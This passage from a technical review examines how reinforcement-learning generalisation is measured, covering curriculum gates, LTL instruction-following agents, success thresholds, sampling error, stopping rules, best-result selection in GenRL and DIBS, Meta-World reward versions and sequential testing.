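| What grows | the range of each physical quantity | the number of blocks |
| What the gate measures | goals reached in a row, averaged over 240 runs | share of 3,000 puzzles solved |
| Upper bar | 20 out of a possible 50 | 95%, rising to 100% |
| Lower bar | 10 | none |
| Size of a step | 0.02 | one block |

To pass the final exam, a policy must solve all 3,000 puzzles, so one with a 99.9% chance of solving each puzzle would pass only about one time in 20. Four of ten training runs passed on blocks world, six of ten on finding paths through graphs, and all ten on sorting lists of numbers.

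The agents that Dong and colleagues tested solved every puzzle with 10 blocks and with 50, four times as many blocks as in the last lesson. One trained agent then solved 100,000 more puzzles without a failure. A memory network, the rival method, solved none. The perfect scores presumably come only from runs that passed the final exam. Six of the ten runs did not pass, so a single new run might not do as well.

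The path-finding agent trained on graphs of up to 12 points and solved every test graph of 50 points. But the start and target were up to five steps apart in training and only four apart in the test, so the test did not cover routes longer than those in training.

### Agents that read their instructions

Another way to get a large pool is to give the agent a description of its task and vary the description. Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) did this in *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in a world built with Minecraft to carry out lists of instructions, such as "visit pig" or "pick up 2 cat". One network learned the individual skills. A second network, the controller, read the list, chose the next skill and decided when to move on. Training lists had one to four instructions, with the maximum length set by the agent's success rate,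 and test lists had 20.

Tasks in this experiment can be unseen in two ways. A list of 20 instructions is new because of its length. A single instruction is new if it combines an action and an object that the agent has practised, but never together. For example, the agent practised visiting and transforming sheep but did not have to pick one up until the test.

The controller solved 95% of the training lists, which had four instructions, 75% of the lists of 20 familiar instructions and 56% of the lists of 20 with unseen ones. If each instruction succeeds independently, 95% success on lists of four implies 98.7% per instruction and 77% on lists of 20, close to the 75% observed. In a flat grid-world version, the same calculation predicts 79% from the training score, and the agent scored 81%. Longer lists therefore did little harm beyond the accumulation of small errors, although the Minecraft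 test also allowed 30 steps per instruction, compared with 20 in training. The unseen combinations account for the further drop to 56%.

Oh's group also tested whether an agent could generalise to new numbers. The agent practised repeating a skill one, three or five times, then had to repeat it two, four, six or seven times, which required both interpolation and extrapolation. An ordinary network succeeded 25% of the time, and an extra training term raised this to 94.5%. The term required the network's internal representations of tasks to follow simple arithmetic, so that, for example, the difference between one and six repetitions matched the difference between two and seven. The agent never practised six or seven repetitions, but those numbers did appear in the extra term. The term therefore supplied the relations between the numbers, as the update does in an inductive family.

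Later agents read formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) instead of lists. *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022) gives the usual definition. A formula combines propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step, using "not", "and", "next" and "until". The formula "p until q" is true of a run if q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before that. A reach-avoid task is written "not unsafe until goal". The formula "eventually q" is the special case of "until" in which nothing has to hold before q becomes true.

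*LTL2Action* (2021) trained one policy on many such formulas. The policy receives an encoding of the whole formula, and a procedure called progression rewrites the formula after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. The policy could follow new formulas much larger than those it was trained on, but these used the same propositions, and only preliminary experiments covered new ones. The policy also converged to better solutions than "myopic" methods, which consider only the next subgoal. A myopic agent told to reach a red zone and then a blue one may go to the nearest red zone, even if it is far from any blue one.

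Even so, a myopic method has done far better on new formulas. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) introduced GenZ-LTL, which splits a formula into a series of subgoals, each with something to reach and things to avoid, and handles them one at a time. A new formula is an unfamiliar input to a policy that reads all of it, but GenZ-LTL's policy receives only one subgoal, which may still be familiar. In the same experiments, one rival method's score fell from 0.90 to 0.82 on one set of more complex formulas and from 0.94 to 0.70 on another.

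This changes what "unseen" means. *One Subgoal at a Time* notes that, for some of its test formulas, the agent had probably met the underlying sequences of subgoals in training, even though the formulas were new. Success on them shows that the agent can put familiar parts in a new order, but not that it can make a movement it never practised, as the arm must for a new block in the tower tasks.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) compares several of these agents, including its own, StructLTL. The table gives success rates on three of the paper's test formulas.

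| Formula | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

StructLTL leads GenZ-LTL by one or two points, about the size of the uncertainty. Its practical advantage is that it does not need GenZ-LTL's hand-designed simplification of the agent's observations, which does not apply in every environment. In a simulated warehouse, the comparison had to use a modified version of GenZ-LTL.

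*PlatoLTL* (2026) varies the propositions themselves. It treats each proposition as an instance of a general predicate, such as being at a particular position, so one policy can handle any number of instances. Two of its baselines need a maximum number in advance because it sets their input size. Training sequences can be lengthened by adding pairs, each with propositions to reach and propositions to avoid. The sampling probabilities affect how much practice the agent gets at each use of a proposition. In one environment, radiation is to be avoided in three-quarters of the draws and reached in only one-sixth. An agent may therefore get much less practice at one use of a proposition than at another, even though neither counts as unseen.

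The most demanding comparison is *SpecRLBench* (2026), which includes tasks that never end. Some formulas require the agent to keep returning to a goal (recurrence), and others require it to reach a condition and then maintain it (persistence). Since no run can finish such a task, the benchmark measures the average number of visits to states that satisfy the formula and the share of runs that break a safety rule. Each cell in the table gives these two numbers in that order.

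| Environment and type of formula | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, recurrence | 2.2 / 56% | 13.0 / 37% | 49.5 / 3% |
| Coloured zones, recurrence | 30.3 / 46% | 44.6 / 34% | 54.9 / 4% |
| Robot arm, recurrence | 9.6 / 25% | 8.4 / 6% | 12.0 / 0% |
| Robot arm, persistence | 1.9 / 18% | 0.8 / 3% | 1.0 / 0% |

GenZ-LTL broke the fewest rules in every environment. GCRL-LTL, which learns to reach goals but does not model safety explicitly, broke the most. On the arm, GenZ-LTL averaged fewer visits than GCRL-LTL on the persistence formulas, and all three methods averaged fewer than two. In the zones, formulas of the same kind led to thousands of visits, so the three methods probably can't make the arm hold a condition for long, even if they read a new formula correctly.

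### Language models and bigger puzzles

Puzzles with adjustable difficulty have since become training material for language models. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 puzzle generators in subjects including algebra, logic, graph theory and games, each with a program that checks the answers. Because a setting controls the difficulty, a trainer can produce practically unlimited small puzzles and keep larger ones for testing. The leading models of 2025 struggled with the harder settings.

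*RLVE* (2025) comes closer to making success a condition for new tasks, with 400 environments that adapt as the model trains. One example task is sorting a list. The model practises the reasoning involved in the hope that it carries over to other problems, even though a short program would sort the list more reliably.

*OMEGA* (2025) separates three ways a problem can be new, only one of which is to make a familiar problem harder (exploratory). The others are to combine several familiar methods (compositional) and to require a different approach (transformative). One of its training problems asks how many different five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Working through the combinations of letters gives six cases and a total of 130 words. If every number in the problem doubles, the same method still works but has 15 cases. A problem that calls for a cleverer method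 than listing cases tests whether the agent can find that method, even if the problem is no longer than the original.

A model's success can fall on bigger puzzles even if it has learned the right method. One that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve about 90% of ten-step puzzles and 37% of 100-step ones. A test of generalisation to larger sizes therefore needs to compare results with this expected fall, as in the calculation for lists of instructions above. Only a steeper fall suggests that the model learned a method that doesn't work at larger sizes. Tong et al. found failures on longer paths that extra computation did not fix, which points to a deeper problem than occasional slips.

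### What a gate leaves unseen

A gate can extend a pool only along the dimensions its designers give it. ADR widened the ranges of dozens of physical quantities, but Akkaya and colleagues point out that it cannot vary an effect the simulator leaves out. To cover such effects, they added small networks with random weights that pushed on the cube and altered the hand's actions. These worked better than networks trained to make the task as hard as possible, and the team attributes this to the random networks' greater variety.

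Designers also limit how far most pools can grow. Oh and colleagues trained their agent on lists of at most four instructions, and it succeeded on 95% of them. Dong and colleagues ended their lessons at 12 blocks, though the runs that passed the last exam could presumably have gone on to 13. The lists of 20 instructions and towers of 50 blocks were unseen because of these limits. When an agent instead stops advancing because it can't pass the gate, the next task is unseen because the agent isn't yet good enough at the current ones. Extrapolation from there is a harder test, since training has already stalled just short of the new tasks.

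Without a fixed list of training tasks, two runs of the same method can also end with different training tasks. If one blocks-world run gets stuck at eight blocks and another reaches 12, a ten-block test is extrapolation for the first and interpolation for the second, so averaging their scores mixes two kinds of result. The pool also changes within a single ADR run. Akkaya and colleagues tested the policy throughout training on a fixed set of hand-chosen simulations, and its score rose as the training ranges widened. Part of that rise may come from the pool growing to cover more of the test.

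The lower bar can also remove tasks the agent has already practised, so a task outside the final pool is not necessarily unseen. To tell which tasks are new to the agent, a researcher needs a record of every task the gate ever admitted.

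## What counts as success

GenRL and DIBS report how many tasks a method solves. Subramanian and colleagues count a task as solved if more than 90% of its 1,000 rollouts satisfy the specification, so a policy that succeeds in 89% of rollouts counts the same as one that never succeeds.

Counting solved tasks can rank two methods in the opposite order from their average success. Suppose a task counts as solved when at least 90% of rollouts succeed. Method A succeeds in 91% of rollouts on four unseen tasks and never succeeds on six others, while method B succeeds in 89% of rollouts on all ten. A solves four tasks and B solves none, but their average success rates are 36% and 89%. A threshold makes sense when a policy is useless unless it is reliable, as with a robot that has to clear a tower without supervision. But it hides how gradually a method's performance declines as tasks become less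 like the training tasks.

### Sampling error

The 1,000 rollouts are a sample, so a policy can pass or fail by luck. If its true success rate is p, the number of successes in n independent rollouts has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For p = 0.88 and n = 1,000, the mean is 880 and the standard deviation is about 10. The policy needs at least 901 successes to pass, which is about two standard deviations above the mean, so it passes about 2% of the time. A policy with a true rate of 0.92 averages 920 successes and passes about 99% of the time.

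With 100 rollouts, the policy with a true success rate of 0.88 averages 88 successes and needs 91 to pass. The standard deviation is now 3.2, so the threshold is less than one standard deviation above the mean, and the policy passes 23% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for several true success rates.

| True success rate | 20 rollouts | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
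| 0.85 | 18% | 6% | below 0.1% |
| 0.88 | 29% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 39% | 45% | 48% |
| 0.92 | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 97% | above 99.9% |

Evaluations in robot learning often use 20 rollouts. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a model that watches video, typically uses 20 per evaluation in simulation and 10 on a real robot. It reports the success rate rather than labelling tasks solved or unsolved, which is sensible with so few rollouts.

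The GenRL preprint gives two versions of the rule. The main text requires a success rate above 0.9, while the appendix also accepts exactly 0.9. With 1,000 rollouts the difference hardly matters, because even a policy with a true success rate of 0.9 has only about a 4% chance of exactly 900 successes. With ten rollouts, the main text's version would require ten successes and the appendix's would require at least nine, so the same policy would pass 35% of the time under the first and 74% under the second.

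### Longer tasks face a higher bar

In the car and drone tasks with several subgoals, the overall success rate is the product of the stages' success rates if each stage succeeds independently, as it is for lists of instructions. With five stages, lowering each stage's rate from 0.98 to 0.97 lowers the overall rate from 0.904, which passes, to 0.859, which fails.

The table shows the success rate each stage needs for the whole task to reach 0.9. It also shows how many unseen tasks GenRL solved after training on six tasks, at the best of five training lengths. These results are for families of car tasks in which the start and all the subgoals move.

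| Subgoals | Rate needed per stage | Unseen tasks solved, no obstacle | Unseen tasks solved, with obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 5 | 5 |

Without an obstacle, the counts fall by more than half as subgoals are added, but this could happen even if GenRL handled later subgoals as well as early ones. Suppose that every stage is equally hard, and that its failure rate grows with the square of the distance beyond the training tasks, passing 10% just after the thirteenth unseen task. The counts for one to five subgoals would then be 13, 9, 7, 6 and 6. The published counts are higher than these at two and three subgoals and slightly lower at five. Success rates for each stage would show how much of the decline comes only from multiplying those rates together.

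### Three denominators

The largest count in the GenRL preprint is 116 unseen tasks solved, in the car family where only the start changes. (The 99 in the published version matches the count in the same family after longer training.) GenRL trained on six tasks, so Subramanian and colleagues divide 116 by 6 and report 1,933% generalisation. This percentage is the ratio of unseen tasks solved to training tasks, not a success rate, so it has no upper limit.

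The percentage also changes with the number of training tasks. GenRL solved 14 unseen cart-pole tasks whether it trained on five tasks or six. The preprint reports the five-task result as 280%, and Subramanian and colleagues report the six-task result as 233% in the published version. The preprint also gives two percentages for what appears to be a single experiment. Thirteen unseen tasks appear as 260% in one table and 217% in another, because the first figure divides by five and the second by six, although both tables list six training tasks.

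For DIBS, Subramanian and colleagues divide the number of unseen tasks solved by the number of unseen tasks in the family. The result runs from 0 to 1, like a success rate. This measure needs a family of fixed size, which DIBS has because its training set includes the last task. If a family has no last task, the experimenter has to decide how many unseen tasks to include, and including more can lower the same policy's score.

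The DIBS paper also reports ratios between methods, such as solving 6.19 times as many unseen tasks as GenRL. A ratio is undefined when the baseline solves nothing, so the paper puts a dash for plain imitation, which solved no tasks. Ratios also don't show the level of performance. Solving 62 tasks against 10 gives about the same ratio as 6 against 1, but with counts as small as 6 and 1, a difference of one or two tasks could easily be luck.

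One result from the GenRL preprint can be written in all three ways. After training on ten car tasks with an obstacle, GenRL solved ten unseen tasks, the state machine solved one, and a single policy that takes the task number as input solved none. The table's test sets of 20 and 50 tasks are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes GenRL would solve none of the additional tasks.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
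|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks per training task | 10 / 10 | 100% |
| Share of a test set of 20 | 10 / 20 | 50% |
| Share of a test set of 50 | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| Ratio to the state machine | 10 / 1 | 10 times |
| Ratio to the single policy | 10 / 0 | undefined |

If the state machine had solved one more task, the ratio of 10 would have dropped to 5.

Results from several benchmarks can be combined by pooling the tasks or by averaging the percentages for each task family. If a method solves all 5 unseen tasks in one family and 9 of 45 in another, pooling gives 28% and averaging gives 60%. The DIBS ratios compare pooled totals, so larger families count for more. *RoboAware* (2026), which tests robots on three suites of different sizes, calculates both kinds of average and labels each figure with the one it uses.

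### When, how close and how long

The threshold applies to the share of successful rollouts, so its meaning depends on how success is defined. SPECTRL's "achieve" is satisfied if its condition holds at any one step, so an agent that passes through the goal and drifts away still succeeds unless the specification includes further requirements.

The success conditions are lenient in places. In the tower tasks, the arm counts as reaching a block when its tip is inside the block's rectangle. The specification doesn't require the block to move, so a rollout succeeds if the tip visits the right places in the right order. In the pendulum family, the stated aim is to keep the pendulum standing, but the condition only compares its angle with the target at a single moment, so a pendulum that swings past upright meets it. The cart-pole condition is stricter, because the pole has to stay near the target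 angle for a set time.

The formula for Acrobot is meant to require the pendulum's tip to rise above a line, but it takes the absolute value of the tip's height, apparently because of a misprint. As written, a pendulum hanging motionless at its lowest point would succeed. The experiments evidently used a different criterion, since GenRL solved no unseen Acrobot tasks early in training.

The tolerance around a goal matters as much as the timing. For the car, reaching a point means coming within a small distance ε of it. In the earlier elbow example, the linear rule was about 0.35 units off by task 7, so the same policy would succeed with a tolerance of 0.5 units and fail with a tolerance of 0.3.

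The number of steps allowed per rollout can also change how many tasks count as solved. GenRL's agents get 15 steps in training and 60 in testing. In the family with 116 solved tasks, each task starts half a unit further right than the last, so the final solved task starts near x = 60 or beyond. If the goal is near the training starts, the car must cover about one unit per step to arrive within 60 steps, or about four to arrive within 15. A longer rollout doesn't always make a task easier, because if the specification includes "ensuring", the car has more steps in which to hit an obstacle.

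The success rate also does not measure speed. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) therefore reports a completion time beside it and counts each failure as taking the full time limit. If two policies both succeed 90% of the time, but one takes a tenth of the time limit when it succeeds and the other takes nine-tenths, their average times are 19% and 91% of the limit.

### Meta-World: an outside case

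The same problems have come up in Meta-World, a much more widely used benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object on a shelf. In most of the tasks, success means bringing an object within a set distance of its goal, from 2 centimetres for pressing the button on a coffee machine to 12 centimetres for pushing with a stick.

Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, the benchmark's official guide, counts an episode as successful if the arm meets the success condition at any step. For agents that train on all the tasks, it prescribes 50 episodes per task, one for each goal position, and averages the success rate over tasks. These are the training goal positions, so the score does not measure generalisation. For agents that learn to adapt, it holds out five tasks, each with 40 new goal positions. The agent may practise on each before being tested on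 it, so this test is not zero-shot.

Researchers have not always used the same rule for success. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) counts success at any point in an episode and notes that this is less restrictive than counting it only at the end, as other researchers do. *Hierarchical Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Automated Macro-Action Discovery* (2024) uses an average that also rewards finishing sooner. A policy that knocks an object through its goal would succeed under the official rule but fail under the end-of-episode rule.

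Time limits have also changed. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) ran the hand-written controllers that come with Meta-World for 100 episodes per task. With 150 steps per episode, 42 of the 50 tasks had success rates above 90%, and with 200 steps all 50 did. The rate on the object-disassembly task rose from 50% to 91%. With a 90% threshold, 50 extra steps would count eight more tasks as solved without any learning. The 91% is uncertain, because 91 successes in 100 episodes are compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%.

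*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the benchmark, addressed another inconsistency. It kept the average success rate as the metric and focused on the reward functions that agents train on. Meta-World's developers had replaced the original rewards, V1, with a new set, V2, and researchers had kept comparing scores across the two. Every multi-task method that McLean and colleagues tested did better with V2. PaCo, which shares some of its weights between tasks, solved 26.2% of episodes on a set of ten tasks with V1 and 73.6% with V2.

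The difference in rewards was enough to reverse a published ranking. The paper that introduced MOORE reported a success rate of 88.7% on the ten tasks, against 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization. But MOORE had been trained with the V2 rewards and Soft Modularization with V1. When McLean and colleagues trained both with V2, MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%. The revised benchmark includes both sets of rewards, and researchers are asked to state which they used.

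Inductive families have no shared benchmark of this kind, and even the two versions of the GenRL paper use different task families and different numbers of training tasks.

### Runs, averages and uncertainty

A thousand rollouts measure one trained policy precisely, but they don't show how another training run would turn out. Researchers need several runs with different random seeds to estimate that, and they have to summarise the results. GenRL reports medians of five runs, and DIBS reports means of ten.

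The median and mean can differ a lot. If five runs solve 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 unseen tasks, the median is 10 and the mean is 6, so the median alone doesn't show that two runs failed completely. If they solve 5, 5, 5, 5 and 99, the median is 5, but one lucky run raises the mean to 24.

Error bars can also measure different things in different papers. The DIBS plots show one standard deviation across ten runs, which measures how much individual runs vary. *SOLE-R1* plots the standard error across its seeds, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs and measures how uncertain the mean is. If the standard deviation is 6 tasks, the standard error is 1.9 tasks with ten runs and 3.5 with the three that *SOLE-R1* uses in simulation.

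McLean and colleagues report results in a better way. They run each method with ten seeds and, following 2021 recommendations by Agarwal and colleagues, give the interquartile mean with a 95% confidence interval. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For eight runs that solve 0, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 20 and 99 tasks, it is 5.75, while the ordinary mean is 18.25. It uses more of the data than the median and is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean. Like the median, it can hide failures in a quarter of a method's runs, so the individual results are still worth printing.

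The intervals also prevent false rankings. On new tasks, McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between MAML trained on either set of rewards and RL² trained on the V2 rewards. RL² is a recurrent method that adapts from its own history. The inductive studies' rankings would be easier to trust with intervals like these, especially where the counts differ by only a few tasks.

A confidence interval is also useful for a single task. With 1,000 rollouts, at least about 920 must succeed for a 95% interval to lie entirely above 0.9. A task with 905 successes counts as solved, although its true success rate may well be below 0.9.

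Tests on real robots are harder because each trial takes time. *WISE* (2026), a method for improving robot policies with simulated practice, uses 20 real trials per task. It resets the scene before each trial, allows no retries or human help, and counts a trial as a success only if the robot finishes the whole task within the time limit. Even 20 successes out of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of about 83%. Showing at the same confidence level that a policy succeeds more than 90% of the time would take 36 successes in a row.

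In simulation, *WISE* gets more from a small sample by running the old and new policies from the same 96 starting conditions. Suppose the old policy succeeds 60 times and the new one 70. With separate samples, that gap could easily be chance. With shared starts, if the new policy succeeded on 12 where the old one failed and failed on only 2 where the old one succeeded, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. GenRL and DIBS compare methods on identical sets of tasks, and using identical starting states as well would take no extra effort in simulation.

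The most informative report for an inductive family would be a success curve, which plots the raw success rate against the task number. It would show whether a method fails suddenly or gradually, and whether a task counted as failed had a success rate of 0.89 or 0. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* comes close to this on other benchmarks by plotting a separate training curve for each of 30 tasks, with a band for the spread across seeds. The Farama Foundation's evaluation code returns each task's success rate along with the average, so Meta-World users can already compare results task by task.

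The same rates give a score distribution, which shows the share of tasks that clear each threshold. In the example from the start of this section, method A clears every threshold up to 0.91 on four tasks out of ten. Method B clears every threshold up to 0.89 on all ten tasks, but none above that on any task. Moving the threshold from just below 0.89 to just above it therefore changes which method looks better.

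## When training and testing stop

GenRL's task families continue indefinitely, so counting the unseen tasks it solves requires a rule for when to stop testing. In the preprint's appendix, Subramanian and colleagues say they test the tasks left out of training in increasing order of task number and count each one on which the policy reaches the 0.9 success threshold. They stop once the policies have failed five tasks in a row.

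Suppose GenRL has trained on tasks 0 to 5. If its policies then solve tasks 6 to 15, fail 16 and 17, solve 18 and fail 19 to 23, testing stops after the fifth failure in a row and the count is 11. The count doesn't show which tasks were solved. Because up to four failures can come before each success, a count of 14 could mean that the policies solved the first 14 unseen tasks or every fifth one up to the seventieth.

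The rule sets no maximum count, but a variable in the code, test_rounds, limits how many unseen tasks are tested, and users can change it. The preprint doesn't give the value used for the published counts. If a run reached the limit before failing five tasks in a row, its count would be a minimum.

Subramanian and colleagues also write that they tested all methods on identical sets of unseen tasks. Because the cut-off shortens the test for a method that fails early, this can only mean that every method started at the same task and went through the tasks in the same order.

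### What five failures allow

The length of the cut-off can change the count enormously. Take a method that solves each unseen task with probability q, independently of the others, and a test that ends after r failures in a row. At the start, and again after every solved task, the test ends without another success only if the next r tasks all fail. The probability of that is a = (1 − q)^r. Otherwise the count rises by one and the situation repeats. The chance of a final count of exactly k is therefore (1 − a)^k × a, and the average count is

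(1 − a)/a = (1 − q)^(−r) − 1.

| Chance of solving each task | Average count, r = 1 | Average count, r = 3 | Average count, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 36 | about 410 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 999 | 99,999 |

A method that fails half of its tasks solves one task on average if the test ends at the first failure, and 31 if it ends after five failures in a row. Requiring more failures in a row also magnifies small differences between methods. When the test ends after five, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the average number of tasks solved by 13. On a fixed set of 15 tasks, the same improvement raises the average from 7.5 to 10.5.

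The count also varies a lot by chance. With q = 0.5 and r = 5, its standard deviation is about 31, as large as its average. About 3% of tests of the same method would end with no solved tasks, and about 4% with 100 or more.

In practice, the chance of success falls as tasks get further from the training tasks, because errors in a policy-evolution rule compound with every step. This weakens the effect of the cut-off. If the chance is 0.9 on the first unseen task, 0.8 on the second and so on down to zero on the tenth, the average count is 2.7 with r = 1 and 4.5 with r = 5, an increase of about two-thirds rather than a factor of 31. If the chance falls by one percentage point per task, the same change in r raises the average from about 11 to more than 40. If a method solves every task up to some point and none after it, the cut-off makes no difference.

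Successes are not independent either. Neighbouring tasks have similar policies, so failures tend to come in groups, which ends a test sooner than the formula predicts. The formula therefore estimates real counts poorly, but it does help identify large counts from families where the success rate falls slowly as the ones to distrust.

In their 2026 paper on certificates, Subramanian and colleagues instead tested every method on a fixed number of tasks beyond the training ones, 15 for the car families and six for the robot arms. A fixed number makes the counts comparable and limits the effect of luck, but a method that can solve 15 tasks gets the same score as one that can solve 100.

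### Five training lengths

In GenRL's pseudocode, training continues until the template coefficients converge. For the preprint's appendix, though, Subramanian and colleagues trained for five fixed numbers of iterations and counted the unseen tasks solved after each. An iteration is one update of the coefficients. Each family in the table below consists of car tasks with a single goal and has six training tasks.

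| What moves | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 116 | 99 | 74 | 15 | 109 | 99 |
| Goal | 21 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Start and goal | 13 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Start, with obstacle | 22 | 21 | 16 | 18 | 59 | 21 |
| Goal, with obstacle | 15 | 13 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Start and goal, with obstacle | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The counts in the top row fall from 116 to 15 and then rise to 109, a swing that compounding could explain. If training changes κ₁ for one weight from 1 to 1.01, the weight is 5% larger by task 5 but 2.7 times as large by task 100. The rewards come only from the training tasks, so they differ little between the two values. A stable count, such as the 8 in the bottom row, suggests a sharp limit instead, in which case the length of the cut-off probably matters little.

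More training did not reliably help. In five of the six families, 200 iterations gave the highest count or tied for it, but on Acrobot the count rose from 0 to 10 as training increased from 100 to 500 iterations. On the two branching families with moving goals, GenRL failed at 200 iterations and solved four or five unseen tasks at 400. Someone therefore has to choose a training length for each family.

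### Choosing the best result

Subramanian and colleagues based their headline percentages on the training length with the highest count of unseen tasks. The 1,933% for the moving start comes from the count of 116 at 200 iterations, and the 983% for the same family with an obstacle comes from the count of 59 at 1,000 iterations. The median counts would give 1,650% and 350%.

Choosing this way inflates the result because each count depends partly on luck, and the highest of five is likely to be one of the luckier ones. In the earlier example with q = 0.5 and r = 5, five equally good policies would each average 31 solved tasks, but the highest of their five counts would average about 71. On a fixed set of 15 tasks, each policy would average 7.5 and the highest of the five scores would average just under 10. Choosing the best result therefore inflates an open-ended count with a five-failure cut-off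 much more than a score on a fixed test.

GenRL's inflation is probably smaller than in this example, since policies from different lengths of the same training run resemble one another. It also varies between settings. With a moving goal and no obstacle, the best count was 21 and the count after the longest training was 10, but with a moving start and an obstacle, the longest training gave the best count.

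The remedy is a validation set, a group of tasks used only to choose between policies. For example, a researcher could train on tasks 0 to 5, pick the training length that does best on tasks 6 to 10, and report results only from task 11 onward. The chosen policy may have done well on tasks 6 to 10 partly by luck, but that luck doesn't affect the reported score.

The validation tasks have to be hard enough to separate the candidates. If the policies from all five training lengths solve tasks 6 to 10, the number solved can't be used to choose between them. Raw success rates would help, since a policy that succeeds in 99% of rollouts on task 10 is probably a better candidate than one that succeeds in 91%. A simpler option is to fix the training length before testing anything. Using 1,000 iterations throughout would have given 109, 10, 11, 59, 10 and 8.

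### Two versions of the same results

In the published version of the GenRL paper, which has no appendix, Subramanian and colleagues do not state when testing ends. A reader who has only that version can't tell that a count of 99 depends on a five-failure cut-off.

The published text gives that 99 for the family where the start and goal both move, but the preprint gives it for the family where only the start moves. Both texts give it for 400 iterations, so the published description is probably wrong, though neither text confirms this.

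The published version also reports 22 solved tasks for the family with a moving start and an obstacle. The preprint reports 22 at 200 iterations and 21 at 400. No single training length in the preprint produces both 99 and 22. Neither figure is the highest in its row, so the published results for these two families are weaker than the preprint's percentages.

GenRL's pendulum count rose from 12 in the preprint, which used five training tasks, to 20 in the published version, which used six. The published text doesn't explain the increase. The extra task may account for it, but the cart-pole and Acrobot counts did not change. Longer training could also explain it, because the preprint's pendulum count was highest at 500 iterations, the longest training it includes.

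### Which tasks count and how long a rollout lasts

GenRL leaves a training task out of a stage's training set if the stage is impossible in that task. To check this, Subramanian and colleagues try to train a policy for the stage on that task alone, and drop the task if training fails.

This test can't distinguish an impossible task from one the learning algorithm is too weak to solve, so it can remove the hardest training tasks, which are often the most informative for extrapolation. It also requires a separate training run for each task and stage, much like the teachers that DIBS trains. Subramanian and colleagues don't say whether their count of simulator steps includes these runs.

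Subramanian and colleagues describe no such filter for the unseen tasks, so an impossible task would count as a failure. If the car's starting position moves half a unit per task and a wall 2.5 units wide lies in its path, five consecutive tasks could start inside the wall. The cut-off would then end the test at the wall, even if the policies would have done well on the other side.

Rollouts also last longer in testing than in training, 60 steps instead of 15. The longer limit makes the goal reachable from distant starting points, but it also affects the results on the training tasks. A policy that needs 40 steps to reach the goal fails in training but passes the test on the same task. GenRL's success on all six training tasks therefore shows that its policies work within 60 steps, not that they learned to succeed within the 15 allowed in training.

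### When DIBS stops

In DIBS, Subramanian and colleagues stop fitting the policy-evolution rule when the imitation loss falls below a threshold or levels off. This loss compares the policies with their teachers on the training tasks only, so the unseen tasks do not affect when fitting stops, and there is no need to choose the best of several training lengths afterwards.

A policy can have a low loss and still fail at its task. The loss averages squared errors over many states, so a policy can copy its teacher almost everywhere and make one large error beside an obstacle. A policy with an error of 1 in one state out of a thousand and no error elsewhere has a loss of 0.001, about the same as a policy with an error of 0.03 in every state. The first may crash while the second drives safely.

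Testing DIBS needs no cut-off, because each of its families has a last task and the unseen tasks lie between the training tasks. Every method is tested on all of them, even after failing one. The DIBS results still involve some selection, because the comparison of teachers with and without the neighbour penalty uses the best run of each version. This can inflate the results in the same way as taking the best of five training lengths.

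### Stopping early without a false result

Evaluators also have to decide how many rollouts to run on each task. GenRL and DIBS use 1,000, which is practical in a simulator but not on a real robot. Evaluators would like to stop as soon as the result is clear.

Standard statistical tests assume a number of trials fixed in advance, so they aren't valid if an evaluator keeps checking the results and stops as soon as a difference appears. Each extra test is another chance to find a difference that isn't there. If two policies are equally good and an evaluator tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) applied a standard test after every trial in simulation, and the rate of false findings exceeded its intended limit.

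Sequential testing solves this by building the repeated looks into the calculation. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give a method called N-SCORE that compares a new policy with an old one. It keeps a running evidence score X, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, one from each policy, it updates the score:

X ← X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

Here r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that N-SCORE sets before the evaluator observes the pair. If X reaches 1/α, the evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better. For a 5% error rate, α is 0.05, so X has to reach 20.

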